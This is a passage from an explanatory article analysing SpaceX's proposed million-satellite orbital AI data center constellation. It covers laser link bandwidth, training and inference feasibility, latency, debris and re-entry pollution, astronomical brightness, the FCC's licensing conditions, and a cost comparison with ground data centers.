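Links at Google's 10 Tbps require satellites to fly much closer together than Starlinks do. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so the power reaching the receiver falls with the square of the distance. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that a receiver 5,000 km away would collect at most 1.6 millionths of a watt. Standard data center equipment could send 24 wavelengths of light at 400 Gbps each, 9.6 Tbps in all, but the receiver would need about 240 millionths of a watt. Satellites up to about 300 km apart could receive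 that much. At distances of a few kilometers or less, they could also run several beams side by side.

So far, Google has sent 800 Gbps in each direction, about a twelfth of its goal, across a short gap in a laboratory. Forethought interprets Google's proposal more cautiously, as 1 to 2 Tbps per transceiver pair.

### Google's cluster of 81 satellites

Keeping satellites close together is difficult because a higher orbit takes longer to complete. If two satellites in circular orbits near 650 km differed in altitude by only 100 meters, the higher one would fall about 940 meters behind on each orbit, or 14 km a day.

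The 81 satellites in Google's proposed cluster avoid this by following orbits that take the same time but have slightly different shapes. A satellite at the edge rises up to 500 meters above the cluster's center during one half of each orbit and sinks up to 500 meters below it during the other. It falls behind while it is high and catches up while it is low, so the cluster returns to the same arrangement after every orbit. The satellites' altitudes therefore differ, although Patel described them as sharing one altitude.

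The cluster would fit within 1 km of its center, with neighbors roughly 100 to 200 meters apart. The Earth's bulge at the equator would slowly distort the cluster's shape. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that thrusters could correct this with a speed change of less than 3 meters per second a year for each kilometer from the center. Flying this close together also adds a risk of collision.

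Patel estimated that such a cluster would provide 15 megawatts (MW) if each satellite carried an Nvidia GB200 rack. His own figure for the rack, about 145 kW with lasers and other electronics, gives less:

81 satellites × 145 kW = about 12 MW

To reach 15 MW, each satellite would need 185 kW.

A 12 MW cluster is small for training. It would hold 5,832 AI chips, about a third as many as Meta used for Llama 3. SpaceX's filings describe about 540,000 existing and planned chips at its Colossus sites, according to The Decoder. In June, the rated power of SpaceX's computers on the ground was about 120 times the cluster's. Van Berkel estimates that frontier training runs use tens of megawatts and that this figure grows 2.2-fold each year.

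Google's first satellite is far smaller. It has four Google chips and about 1 kW of solar power, and can run one chip for roughly 20 minutes at a time, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Orbital Compute Has Two Business Models. Only One Has a P&L* (2026). Google made contact with it in early October and plans to test an optical link between two satellites next, as Neely reported in *The orbital computing business is sending less data home* (2026).

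### Training across 8,000 satellites

Matching a one-gigawatt site would take about 10,000 satellites in close formation, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX wants to put data centers in orbit*. Van Berkel modeled 8,000 satellites, arranged in a flat sheet or in a cube with 20 along each side. At Google's spacing, the sheet would have a radius of about 10 km.

The satellites in this model send data only to their neighbors, so a message may need dozens of hops to cross the formation. Ground data centers use layers of switches that connect any two racks in four to six hops. To compare the networks, van Berkel divides each one in half and calculates how much data can pass between the halves per second.

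The example is a model with a trillion parameters that learns from a million tokens at each step. On 8,000 ground racks, the calculation takes about 3 milliseconds:

6 operations × 10¹² parameters × 10⁶ tokens ÷ (2 × 10²¹ operations per second) = 0.003 seconds

About 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 terabytes (TB), then have to cross between the halves. Van Berkel's figures give these times for one crossing:

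| Network | Capacity between halves | Time to move 12 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Ground data center | 28,800 TB per second | 0.4 milliseconds |
| Cube, 100 Gbps lasers | 10 TB per second | 1.2 seconds |
| Flat sheet, 100 Gbps lasers | 2.25 TB per second | 5.3 seconds |
| Cube, 10 Tbps lasers | 1,000 TB per second | 12 milliseconds |
| Flat sheet, 10 Tbps lasers | 225 TB per second | 53 milliseconds |

With 100 Gbps lasers, the chips would compute for 3 milliseconds and then wait for more than a second. The usual methods of averaging gradients would lengthen the wait because they send data across the middle of such a network more than once. Van Berkel concludes that training would cost at least 100 times as much in orbit, but calls this a rough indication from a crude model.

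Google's faster lasers would greatly change the result. In the cube, the exchange would take four times as long as the computing, so chips that could not compute during the exchange would be idle about 80% of the time. Processing more tokens between exchanges would reduce the waiting, but a model stops learning well if the batches get too large. Each hop also adds delay. Van Berkel assumes 20 microseconds per hop, or 0.6 milliseconds across the cube, compared with 0.004 milliseconds on the ground. Better equipment could remove most of this delay, since light travels 200 meters in less than a microsecond.

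Larger satellites would not help, because if each had eight times the computing power, the cube would need only ten along each side and only a quarter as many links would cross its middle. Van Berkel suggests adding satellites that only switch data, as the switches in a ground data center do. Starcloud's long-term plan is to dock modules of roughly 40 MW to a central spine, which would avoid laser links between them. Forethought points out that nobody has yet attempted that kind of assembly in space.

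Van Berkel considers cost-effective training of frontier models in orbit "not credible" within two to three years and thinks even ten years is optimistic. That assessment seems right for training that has to combine gradients at every step.

Reinforcement learning could suit orbit better. A model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the company adjusts the model to favor the better ones. The attempts are inference, so separate satellites could make them while a ground site adjusts the model. The satellites would need regular copies of the adjusted model. A model with 5 trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 5 TB, which a 100 Gbps laser could deliver in 400 seconds. With hourly updates, each satellite would use one laser for receiving 11% of the time.

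### How much data has to come down

Patel calculated that 100 GW of satellites running a 5-trillion-parameter model would produce about 58 billion tokens a second. At four bytes per token, which is about four letters of English text, the total is small:

58 billion tokens × 4 bytes = about 230 gigabytes per second (1.9 Tbps)

A NASA mission sent data from orbit to the ground by laser at 200 Gbps in 2023, so ten such links could carry all of that text. Divided among the 833,000 AI1 satellites needed for 100 GW at 120 kW each, the text comes to about 2.2 megabits per second per satellite, less than half the rate of a typical high-definition video stream. Sending a satellite its 5 TB model once would transfer as much data as seven months of its answers.

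The number of tokens Patel calculated is uncertain. If the model used all its parameters for every token, each 145 kW rack would have to perform about 0.84 billion billion operations a second, compared with the roughly 0.5 billion billion that van Berkel gives for a current rack. But many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so they can produce more text with the same power. At the 0.213 joules per token that Gaalema and colleagues estimated for Nvidia's Rubin chip, 100 GW would produce eight times as many tokens as Patel calculated. About 75 links of 200 Gbps each could still carry them.

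Patel's calculation covers only the text that the model writes. Long inputs add upload traffic, but even long texts are small files. A 100,000-token document is about 400 kilobytes. If users sent ten tokens for every one they received, they would upload 2.3 TB per second in total.

Pictures and video need much more capacity than text. Suppose a one-megabyte picture takes as much computing as 1,000 tokens of text. If the satellites made only pictures, they would send down 58 TB per second, 250 times as much data as for text, and would need about 2,300 of the 200 Gbps ground links. Each satellite would still use less than 1% of the capacity of one 100 Gbps laser, so the bottleneck would be the connection to the ground. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say lasers there still have to cope with turbulent air and track fast-moving satellites precisely. Video could need even more capacity, especially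 if users streamed it to a model continuously.

### Which users would notice the delay

Light takes about 4 milliseconds to travel 600 km up to a satellite and back. Equipment and indirect routes add to this, and Starlink's median delay is about 25 milliseconds, according to ABI Research's *SpaceX’s IPO*. Pueyo gives 30 milliseconds for a round trip to a satellite 5,000 km away. Patel estimates up to 50 milliseconds for a round trip from anywhere on Earth through Starlink to a satellite in sun-synchronous orbit.

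That maximum is too low for some users, because satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit stay close to the line between day and night. At noon near the equator, the nearest one may be about 10,000 km away, and the round trip takes at least 67 milliseconds at the speed of light. Users farther north or south have a shorter path because the orbit passes near the poles. Satellites in the tilted orbits SpaceX applied for could serve the tropics from closer range, but they would spend more time in the Earth's shadow.

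Orbital data centers may respond faster to users whose nearest data center on the ground is on another continent. Light travels about 50% faster in a vacuum than in optical fiber, and IEEE ComSoc's *SpaceX FCC filing to launch up to 1M LEO satellites* estimates that laser links could cut the delay for intercontinental inference to below 50 milliseconds.

Most people using a chatbot would not notice an extra 50 milliseconds. The delay comes once, before the answer starts, and does not slow the words that follow. It matters even less for an AI agent that works alone for ten minutes, but an agent in orbit that consulted a database on the ground 1,000 times, waiting for each reply, would lose 50 seconds. Delay matters more for voice assistants because people usually leave only about 200 milliseconds between turns in a conversation. Fast games, financial trading and the control of moving machines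 should stay on the ground. A car traveling at 30 meters per second, for example, covers 1.5 meters in 50 milliseconds.

### Satellite images

Satellites already process some of their own images, a use of orbital computing that even skeptics accept. Li and colleagues describe how the European Space Agency's Φsat-1 used AI to discard cloudy or poor-quality images before sending the rest to Earth. In *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute*, Saxena (2026) says small onboard computers could also warn farmers about crop problems and defense agencies about possible threats.

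Companies are starting to sell data processing in orbit as a service. In October, Axiom Space and Kepler Communications said they had two data center nodes running on Kepler satellites, according to Neely. Neely adds that cheaper launches and data links could weaken the business, because operators might then find it cheaper to send all their data to the ground.

Processing images on satellites requires far less computing power than SpaceX plans to launch. Φsat-1 and similar satellites usually run one model for one task. Li and colleagues expect training and long-term storage to stay on the ground.

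### How much AI work could move

If the network were the only constraint, orbital data centers could handle most text inference, much of the inference in reinforcement learning, and nearly all the initial processing of satellite images. They could also run image and video services if companies built enough ground links. The largest training runs and the services most sensitive to delay would stay on Earth. BCG estimates that satellites could capture 10 to 15% of the AI data center market by 2040, which is well below the share the network would allow.

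SpaceX aims to add 100 GW of satellite computing capacity a year. Van Berkel cites a December 2025 McKinsey forecast that the world will add well under 100 GW of data center capacity for inference in 2030. If that forecast is right, new inference work could not fill 100 GW of new satellites that year, even if all of it ran in orbit.

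## Debris, crowded orbits and the night sky

Even if SpaceX found enough work for a million satellites, it would have to fly them safely. About 17,000 satellites orbit the Earth today, so adding Starmind would multiply the total by about 60. If each satellite lasted five years, SpaceX would have to retire and replace 200,000 a year, or one every 2.6 minutes.

A retired satellite can burn up in the atmosphere and leave metal there, or it can stay in space, where other satellites may hit it. The FCC has not yet decided which option SpaceX may use for most of the constellation.

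### Why altitude matters

Kessler syndrome is a chain reaction in which debris from one collision hits other satellites, and debris from those collisions hits still more. Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais of NASA described the process in 1978. It would take years or decades to develop, because even crowded orbits are mostly empty space.

Traces of air slow debris until it falls, but the air gets much thinner with height. As a rough guide, debris below 600 km falls within several years, debris at 800 km can take a century or more, and debris above 1,000 km takes about a thousand years.

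SpaceX's license covers heights from 500 to 1,002 km, so it includes both kinds of orbit. But in March 2026, when the company gave the FCC an example of how it might arrange the constellation, it put no satellites below 600 km. The layout appears in SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), its reply to critics of the application. The last column is calculated from it:

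| Height | Type of orbit | Satellites | Distance to the next satellite in the same ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 686–718 km | Tilted about 30° to the equator | 249,750 | 134 km |
| 707–744 km | Sun-synchronous | 244,882 | 4 km |
| 946–978 km | Tilted about 30° to the equator | 249,750 | 138 km |
| 967–1,002 km | Sun-synchronous | 253,858 | 4 km |

Satellites that failed in these bands could no longer steer and would come down slowly. SpaceX told the FCC that it had only one inactive satellite in orbit and more than 10,000 working ones. At that rate, a million satellites would include about 100 dead ones. But Starlinks fly low enough that dead ones fall fairly soon, so the count leaves out earlier failures. If one in 1,000 of the satellites SpaceX launched each year died at its working height, the company would add 200 dead satellites a year.

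SpaceX plans to release new satellites at low altitude and check them before they climb, so any that fail immediately will soon burn up. This doesn't help with satellites that fail after they have climbed, for example three years later.

AI1's shape should help, though. Drag slows an object more when it has more area per kilogram, and AI1 has about 600 square meters of panels on a satellite of around two tons. If it failed and tumbled, it would probably fall more than ten times as fast as a compact satellite at the same height. Dense fragments from a collision, such as pieces of a pump, would stay in orbit much longer.

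### Amazon, Viasat and the "wall of satellites"

Amazon and Viasat, which both compete with Starlink, petitioned the FCC in March to deny the application. Amazon called the plan speculative and said SpaceX could hold orbits it never used. It also warned of a "wall of satellites" that would obstruct other companies' launches. Viasat warned of congestion, collisions and radio interference.

SpaceX replied that its satellites would take up only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 km. To get this figure, it drew a tube 1 km wide around each of the 1,544 rings in its layout:

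1,544 rings × about 35,500 cubic km = about 55 million cubic km

55 million ÷ 1.1 trillion cubic km = 0.005%

The arithmetic is right, but it understates how much of the region the constellation would affect. The bands that contain the rings fill about 7% of the region, and anything passing through them would have to avoid satellites moving at 7.5 km per second. In a sun-synchronous ring, a satellite would pass any given point every half second.

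Even so, "wall" is an exaggeration. A rocket that climbed through all four bands to a high orbit without checking for traffic would have very roughly a one in 100,000 chance of a collision, assuming that it and each satellite together made a target of about 1,000 square meters. Launch companies do check, and SpaceX publishes its satellites' predicted positions about once an hour. The FCC adopted rules in July 2026 that require other operators to share such data too.

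TechSpot reported that a satellite from a Chinese rocket passed within 656 feet (200 meters) of a SpaceX satellite in December 2025. SpaceX was lowering its Starlink satellites by about 44 miles to reduce near misses, but it planned to put Starmind higher.

If satellites moved at random, a constellation with 60 times as many would have about 3,600 times as many close approaches between its satellites, because each could meet any of the others. SpaceX can prevent most of these by arranging its satellites in orderly rings. It doesn't control other operators' satellites or old debris, so it should still expect about 60 times as many close approaches to those.

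FCC chairman Brendan Carr answered Amazon on X on 11 March, five days after the company filed its petition. He wrote that Amazon would be roughly 1,000 satellites short at its own deployment deadline and should deal with that "rather than spending their time and resources filing petitions". SpaceX made the same point, saying Amazon had launched 180 of the 3,236 satellites in its license. Amazon's delays don't affect whether a million satellites would crowd the orbits, though they may explain why it wanted to slow a rival.

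### Could one collision close off space?

Breakthrough Journal argues that nobody knows how to remove space debris, so a single incident could threaten all space missions until someone finds a way. Past incidents suggest that one collision would do less harm. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapons test at about 860 km, leaving more than 3,000 trackable pieces. Two years later an American and a Russian satellite collided at about 790 km and left some 2,000 more. Operators have had to dodge the pieces ever since, but the number of working satellites has still grown more than tenfold.

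Altitude also affects how long debris stays in orbit. When Russia destroyed a satellite at about 480 km in 2021, it created over 1,500 trackable pieces, most of which burned up within a few years. Even a full chain reaction of collisions would mainly ruin certain altitudes for satellites that stay there for years, with less risk to a rocket bound for the Moon, which would cross them in minutes.

The essay's worry is more reasonable for SpaceX's upper bands. In computer models run by NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA), debris kept increasing even when all launches stopped, because collisions made new pieces faster than drag removed them. SpaceX would add half a million satellites near 1,000 km, where drag removes almost nothing within a human lifetime.

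The claim about removal is too strong for large objects, because spacecraft have already retrieved or moved some of them. Space shuttle astronauts brought two stranded satellites back to Earth in 1984. In 2022 a Chinese spacecraft towed a dead navigation satellite out of its high orbit. In 2024 the Japanese company Astroscale flew an inspection craft to within about 15 meters of a spent rocket stage, as practice for a later mission to remove it.

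Each of these missions dealt with one or two objects, at a cost that makes sense for a large rocket stage but not for thousands of fragments. Breakthrough Journal is therefore close to right about the debris from a collision. Removal could be more useful before a collision, if SpaceX paid for tugs to collect dead satellites while they were still intact.

Governments could also require companies to leave less debris. But in January 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration withdrew a proposed rule that would have made rocket companies dispose of their used upper stages, SatNews reported. Starship's upper stage is meant to return to Earth, so SpaceX may leave few stages in orbit, but Starmind would still have to avoid those left by others.

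### What small debris does to a satellite

Satellites will also collide with objects too small to track. Marcy (2026), in *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*, cites an ESA count of more than a million objects between 1 and 10 cm across in low Earth orbit. A satellite that flies over the poles meets debris from equatorial orbits almost at right angles, at about 10 km per second. A one-kilogram piece would hit with this much energy:

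½ × 1 kg × (10,000 m/s)² = 50 million joules

Marcy concludes that debris larger than a few centimeters would severely damage panels and computers. AI1 could not avoid most of it, because ground radars generally track only objects wider than about 10 cm.

The paper uses no new data and does not simulate collisions, so it does not estimate how often such impacts would happen. It also assumes a very different satellite from SpaceX's. Marcy calculates that generating 5 GW of solar power would take a square array of 15 square kilometers, about 4 km on each side. AI1's panels have 1/25,000 of that area, and the satellite should be much easier to steer.

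Using small satellites would limit the damage from an impact to one satellite, but it wouldn't prevent impacts, because a million AI1s would have 600 square kilometers of panels in total, as much as 40 of Marcy's arrays. The International Space Station has survived more than 1,400 recorded impacts, most of which left only pits and craters. Many hits on AI1's panels would likewise destroy only a few solar cells, but a large piece that struck the central module could disable the satellite and create more debris.

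### Burning up 200,000 satellites a year

Operators limit debris by bringing old satellites down to burn up, but this leaves metal in the atmosphere. In 2023, Daniel Murphy and colleagues published measurements taken by research aircraft in the stratosphere, which includes the ozone layer. About 10% of the larger sulfuric acid particles they found contained aluminum and other metals from burned-up rockets and satellites.

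The effect of this metal is much less certain than its presence. In 2024, José Ferreira and colleagues used a computer simulation to estimate that a 250 kg satellite leaves about 30 kg of aluminum oxide when it re-enters. The particles may stay in the atmosphere for decades and could help chlorine destroy ozone. The team estimated that satellites that re-entered in 2022 left about 17 tons, and that the large constellations then planned could leave 360 tons a year.

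Starmind would be far beyond that range. If an AI1 weighed 1.7 to 2.1 tons and turned the same share of its mass into aluminum oxide:

12% × 1.7 to 2.1 tons × 200,000 satellites = about 41,000 to 50,000 tons a year

That is more than 100 times the projection for the other constellations. AI1 may contain proportionally less aluminum, since much of it is solar cells, but even a tenth of that figure would be over ten times the projection.

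SpaceX points to two ESA studies that found the effect of satellites burning up in the atmosphere is negligible compared with that of other human activities. The FCC relied on those studies when it licensed Starlink satellites, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision. But those rulings concerned constellations of thousands, and an effect that is negligible for 7,500 satellites may not be for a million.

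SpaceX acknowledges gaps in the science. It has offered to start with far fewer satellites, time some re-entries so scientists can measure them, and adjust its plans as results come in. That would be useful if SpaceX or a regulator were willing to stop the expansion after a bad result. The company committed to "any necessary adjustments" but did not say what measurement would trigger them.

SpaceX also argued that the FCC did not have to conduct an environmental review. American law exempts federal decisions whose effects fall entirely outside the country, and SpaceX says this exemption covers operating satellites, including bringing them down. That is harder to accept for re-entry than for flight, because metal particles from re-entry spread through the atmosphere over every country, including the United States.

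### A brighter sky

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, and a lower number means a brighter object. A difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness. In a dark sky, people with good eyesight can see objects as faint as about magnitude 6, and astronomers have asked operators to keep satellites fainter than magnitude 7.

SpaceX has made progress toward that goal with Starlink. Space.com's *SpaceX plan for 1 million orbiting AI data centers could ruin astronomy* says the company used less reflective materials and tilted the satellites' panels, which brought newer ones close to the recommended limit. The astronomer John Barentine told the site that the data-center plan undermined those gains.

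Marcy predicts that 4 km arrays would shine at magnitude −5.5 to −7, brighter than Venus. The estimate is scaled up from a Starlink satellite, which has about 105 square meters of panels and appears at magnitude 6 to 7.5. An array with 140,000 times the area should reflect 140,000 times the light, making it about 13 magnitudes brighter. In the abstract, Marcy writes that these arrays would hide stars for minutes, but the main text gives several seconds. At orbital speed, a 4 km object would pass in front of a star in about half a second.

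The same scaling gives a more useful estimate for AI1:

600 m² ÷ 105 m² = 5.7 times the light, or 1.9 magnitudes brighter

An AI1 satellite at Starlink's altitude would appear at magnitude 4.1 to 5.6, bright enough to see without a telescope in a dark sky. At 1,000 km it would be fainter, at 5.4 to 6.9. SpaceX's goal for Starmind is magnitude 7, so the satellites would have to reflect less light per square meter than Starlink satellites do. SpaceX said in its March filing that it was testing ways to shade and tilt the satellites' panels, radiators and bodies. Dimming them may be easier in a dawn-dusk orbit, because the panels face the Sun and are edge-on to the ground directly below.

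Higher satellites stay in sunlight longer after dark. Marcy calculates that an observer at middle latitudes would see dawn-dusk satellites at 500 km for about 90 minutes after sunset and again before sunrise. By the same geometry, satellites at 1,000 km would be visible for about two hours. Under SpaceX's March layout, an average place on Earth would have about 59,000 satellites above its horizon at any time, though many of those in tilted orbits would be in shadow late at night.

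The American Astronomical Society (AAS), the main US organization of professional astronomers, asked the FCC to deny the application. According to *Galileo Didn't Have to Put Up With This*, by the blogger elmerdata, the AAS argued that the satellites could be larger and brighter than Starlinks, and that there would be too many for astronomers to keep scheduling observations around them. Some could spoil an entire image at the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which photographs very wide areas of the sky. After SpaceX replied, the AAS wrote that nothing in the reply resolved the harm to federally funded observatories.

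Heat may be harder to hide than reflected light. A radiator at 60°C gives off most of its energy as infrared light with wavelengths around 9 micrometers, which some telescopes on the ground observe. SpaceX can shade a panel from view, but a radiator must emit infrared light to cool the satellite. It continues to do so in the Earth's shadow, where the satellite reflects no sunlight. SpaceX says no widely accepted limit exists for this kind of light and that it is working with the National Science Foundation on one.

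### What the FCC approved in November

The FCC's decision of 25 November 2026 gave SpaceX only part of what it had asked for. Instead of waiving the deployment deadlines, the FCC set four, and satellites count toward them only once they are working in their assigned orbits, as GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) explains:

| Deadline | Working satellites |
|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 |
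| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 |

The early deadlines are easy by the FCC's standards. When it approved 7,500 more Starlinks in January, it gave SpaceX less than three years to have half of its second-generation satellites working, according to Advanced Television's *FCC approves extra 7,500 Starlink satellites* (2026). SpaceX could meet the early deadlines even if it launched its first Starmind satellite almost five years after the latest date in Musk's cost forecast.

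To meet the last deadline, SpaceX would have to go from 500,000 satellites to a million in two years. Adding 250,000 a year would take about eight fully loaded Starships a day, not counting launches to replace old satellites. The license lasts 15 years from the date SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. If SpaceX certified that satellite at the end of 2027, the license would expire about two years after the deadline for the full million.

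The FCC licensed two bands of radio frequencies, which SpaceX may use only as a backup for tracking and commands when the laser links fail. It did not assess whether AI1 would work or whether its computing would be cheap enough to sell, so the license does not mean the FCC thinks the plan will succeed. SpaceX must stop any transmission that causes harmful interference, which addresses much of Viasat's complaint about radio.

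The conditions on debris matter more. The FCC authorized up to a million satellites but accepted SpaceX's debris plan for only two of the license's six altitude bands, both below 600 km. The other four start at 686 km or higher, and GeekRadar reports that SpaceX must submit a final debris plan and have its license modified before it can use them. SpaceX's March layout put the entire constellation at those higher altitudes.

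The FCC had a precedent from January, when it put off its decision on 14,988 other Starlink satellites, including those meant to fly above 600 km. The first Starmind satellites will probably fly lower. In *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*, Boucher (2026) expects them to orbit just below some of Canada's satellites.

SpaceX also wanted an exemption from the FCC's five-year rule. *Mitigation of Orbital Debris in the New Space Age*, which the FCC adopted in 2022, requires operators in low Earth orbit to bring a satellite down within five years of the end of its mission. SpaceX wanted the option of moving some of the higher satellites to a disposal orbit around the Earth or into orbit around the Sun. The FCC deferred its decision and said SpaceX would have to justify any such plan before launching those satellites.

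Either alternative would keep metal out of the atmosphere, but sending a satellite out of Earth's orbit would take roughly 20 times as much propellant as lowering its orbit to 300 km, or more, and the rocket would have to lift that propellant. With the efficient, low-thrust engines that Starlinks use, leaving Earth's orbit from 1,000 km requires a velocity change of about 7.4 km per second, compared with less than 0.4 km per second for lowering the orbit. A disposal orbit around the Earth would take less propellant to reach, but 200,000 more dead satellites could arrive there every year.

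The FCC ruled that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction, according to Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*. SpaceX had argued the same about the brightness of its satellites. The AAS said it was "disheartened and dismayed" and that the FCC should consider astronomy because no other licensing agency can. Carr did not address this argument when he announced the decision. He called the decision "a historic first" and said Starmind and its competitors would extend America's lead in "Super Intelligence".

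That leaves nobody in the United States responsible for deciding how bright a million satellites may be or how much metal they may leave in the stratosphere. A United Nations committee will discuss satellites and astronomy every year through 2029, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), but it has not produced an agreement that binds SpaceX.

The FCC kept some control over collision risk. SpaceX must report twice a year how many satellites are in orbit, how many have re-entered and how often it acted to avoid a close approach. If SpaceX starts in the two lower bands, the FCC will have records from working AI1 satellites before it has to decide whether to allow hundreds of thousands more at higher altitudes, where debris lasts for centuries.

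## What orbital computing would cost compared with the ground

By Patel's rough estimate, chips make up about 70% of a data center's cost and energy only about 15%. To match the cost on the ground, an operator in orbit would have to pay for rockets, satellites and broken chips with what it saved on energy and buildings.

### What orbit can save

A more detailed cost model, which Epoch AI published in May 2026, leaves even less to save on electricity. It describes a typical American data center with 1 GW of Nvidia GB200 racks, owned by a large technology company and powered by the grid. The owner pays about $8.5 billion a year, including financing, and servers account for 60% of that. The model's inputs give this electricity bill:

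1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 71% × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 per kWh = $0.59 billion a year

The 1.14 allows for cooling and other overheads, and the 71% is the computer equipment's average power use as a share of its full power. Electricity is 7% of the yearly total, less than half of Patel's share. Nishball and colleagues use slightly different inputs and get about 8%. If power cost $170 per megawatt-hour, the top of their range for on-site generators, electricity would make up 13% of Epoch AI's total, which is closer to Patel's share.

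How long the chips last affects the cost much more than electricity does. Epoch AI's total rises to about $13 billion a year if the computer equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven, a difference of ten times the electricity bill.

Orbit also does away with the building, its cooling plant and its grid connection. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that 1 GW of servers costs $44 billion to build, with $30 billion for computer hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Nishball and colleagues assume that a ground data center lasts 15 years. If the $14 billion is spread evenly over that time, five years of use costs $4.7 billion.

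Five years of electricity adds $3.0 billion. Staff, maintenance, land and taxes add about $1.5 billion, based on van Berkel's yearly figures. Moving to orbit can therefore save about $9 billion per gigawatt over five years. Orbit is cheaper only if its added costs total less than that.

### One gigawatt for five years

The comparison below uses these inputs:

- **Chips and servers:** $25.6 billion in both places, from Forethought.
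- **Ground costs:** the building, electricity and running costs above.
- **Satellites without their chips:** $5 billion, near the top of the range that Forethought's totals imply.
- **Launch:** 14,300 tons of satellites, from AI1's published 70 watts per kilogram, at $100 per kilogram or at today's $1,500.
- **Failed chips:** 9% a year in orbit, Forethought's rate, which takes about 25% more satellites to make up. On the ground, 5% spare chips, the most that Nishball and colleagues allow.
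- **Delay:** six idle months before the chips start work in orbit. This is an illustration, since Patel does not say how long the delay would last.

Forethought's figures imply that a gigawatt of satellites, excluding chips, would cost about $3.3 billion if launches cost $100 per kilogram and $5.4 billion if they cost $250. In the $100 case, everything except the chips costs $9.4 billion, or $6.8 billion without the 38% allowance for failures. The radiator figures imply a satellite mass of about 35 kg per kilowatt, so launching a gigawatt costs $3.5 billion, which leaves the $3.3 billion for the satellites.

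| Cost over five years, $ billion (rounded) | Ground | Orbit, $100 per kg | Orbit, $1,500 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 25.6 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Building, or satellites without chips | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Launch | – | 1.4 | 21.4 |
| Electricity | 3.0 | – | – |
| Staff, maintenance, land and taxes | 1.5 | – | – |
| Spare chips, or extra satellites | 1.3 | 8.0 | 13.0 |
| Six idle months | – | 3.2 | 3.2 |
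| **Total** | **36.0** | **43.2** | **68.2** |

At today's launch price, computing in orbit costs nearly twice as much as on the ground. At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, it would still cost 20% more, but launch would no longer be the main reason. Launch would cost $1.4 billion, while failed chips and idle months would together cost $11.2 billion.

The chips cost $32 billion with the extra satellites included. The six idle months use up a tenth of the chips' five-year life, which amounts to $3.2 billion, or about $530 million a month.

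The orbital totals leave out ground control and data links, so they slightly understate the cost of orbit. The links would be cheap, at least for text. By Patel's estimate, a gigawatt of AI computing would produce about 73 million gigabytes of answers a year, which would cost $73 million to send down even at a dollar per gigabyte.

The comparison also leaves out financing costs. Nishball and colleagues assume that financing a ground data center costs 10.3% a year. At the same rate, orbit would be 16% more expensive than the ground instead of 20%, because a building ties up money for longer than a satellite does. But they expect investors to demand 15% a year for early orbital projects, which would make orbit about 30% more expensive.

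### Which assumptions change the winner

The next table starts from the case with launches at $100 per kilogram and changes the inputs shown in each row.

| Change | Ground, $ billion | Orbit, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 43.2 |
| Launches cost nothing | 36.0 | 41.5 |
| Satellites cost nothing, apart from their chips | 36.0 | 37.0 |
| Satellites cost $2 million each, plus chips | 36.0 | 57.8 |
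| No idle months | 36.0 | 40.0 |
| 2% of chips fail each year | 36.0 | 36.4 |
| 2% of chips fail each year, and one idle month | 36.0 | 34.1 |
| Chips cost half as much | 22.6 | 25.6 |
| Ground power costs $170 per megawatt-hour | 39.1 | 43.2 |

Neither free launches nor free satellites alone would make computing in orbit cheaper than on the ground. Reliable chips alone would bring the cost almost down to that of the ground, and launching those chips within a month of purchase would make orbit 5% cheaper. Musk's claim that chips rarely fail after passing early tests therefore matters as much to his cost forecast as the price of Starship. Reliability and quick launches also conflict, because longer testing finds more bad chips but keeps the good ones idle.

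The price of the satellite could cancel all of these gains. At $5 billion per gigawatt, an AI1 without its chips would cost $600,000, or about $350 per kilogram, which is very cheap for a spacecraft. Forethought itself, in discussing anti-satellite weapons, puts the cost of replacing a satellite in the low millions of dollars. Each extra million on the price of an AI1 would add $8.3 billion per gigawatt, before counting the extra satellites needed to cover failures. SpaceX would therefore need its planned factory to make AI1s far more cheaply than companies normally make satellites.

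Cheaper chips would narrow the gap because each failure and each idle month would waste less money. Nishball and colleagues expect operators in orbit to use smaller, more efficient chips, similar to those in Tesla's cars. Halving the price of chips would reduce orbit's extra cost from $7.2 billion to $3.1 billion. The ground would still be cheaper because its operators could buy the same chips.

With the other inputs unchanged, computing on the ground would cost as much as computing in orbit only if power on the ground rose to about $287 per megawatt-hour, almost three and a half times the price Epoch AI assumes.

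The comparison also depends on who pays for a dead chip. Nishball and colleagues add about 2% to the price of ground servers for service and keep up to 5% of chips as spares, so most failures on the ground cost the operator little. Forethought assumes that operators in both places must buy the same replacement chips, and that only the operator in orbit also loses the power supply and cooling around each dead chip. If replacement chips cost the same in both places, orbit would cost $36.2 billion and the ground $34.7 billion, and without the idle months orbit would be slightly cheaper.

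The number of extra satellites an operator needs depends on how chips fail. On the ground, a technician can fix a loose connection for almost nothing, but a dead chip means paying for a replacement. Nishball and colleagues say that 3 to 6% of the chips in a ground cluster fail each year in ways that need human help. If all of those were lost in orbit, an operator would need 8 to 16% more satellites rather than 25%.

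### Why the published estimates disagree

Deutsche Bank is the most pessimistic about today's costs. It put the cost of a gigawatt in orbit at no less than seven times the cost on the ground, and expected the two to become nearly equal well into the 2030s. Nishball and colleagues calculate a little over four times. These ratios depend heavily on which costs are included. By Nishball and colleagues' figures, building in orbit costs eight times as much as building on the ground if the chips are left out, but about three times as much if they are included.

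They worked out the cost in detail for a very small data center of 16 Nvidia B300 chips, drawing 30.5 kW, built with today's technology:

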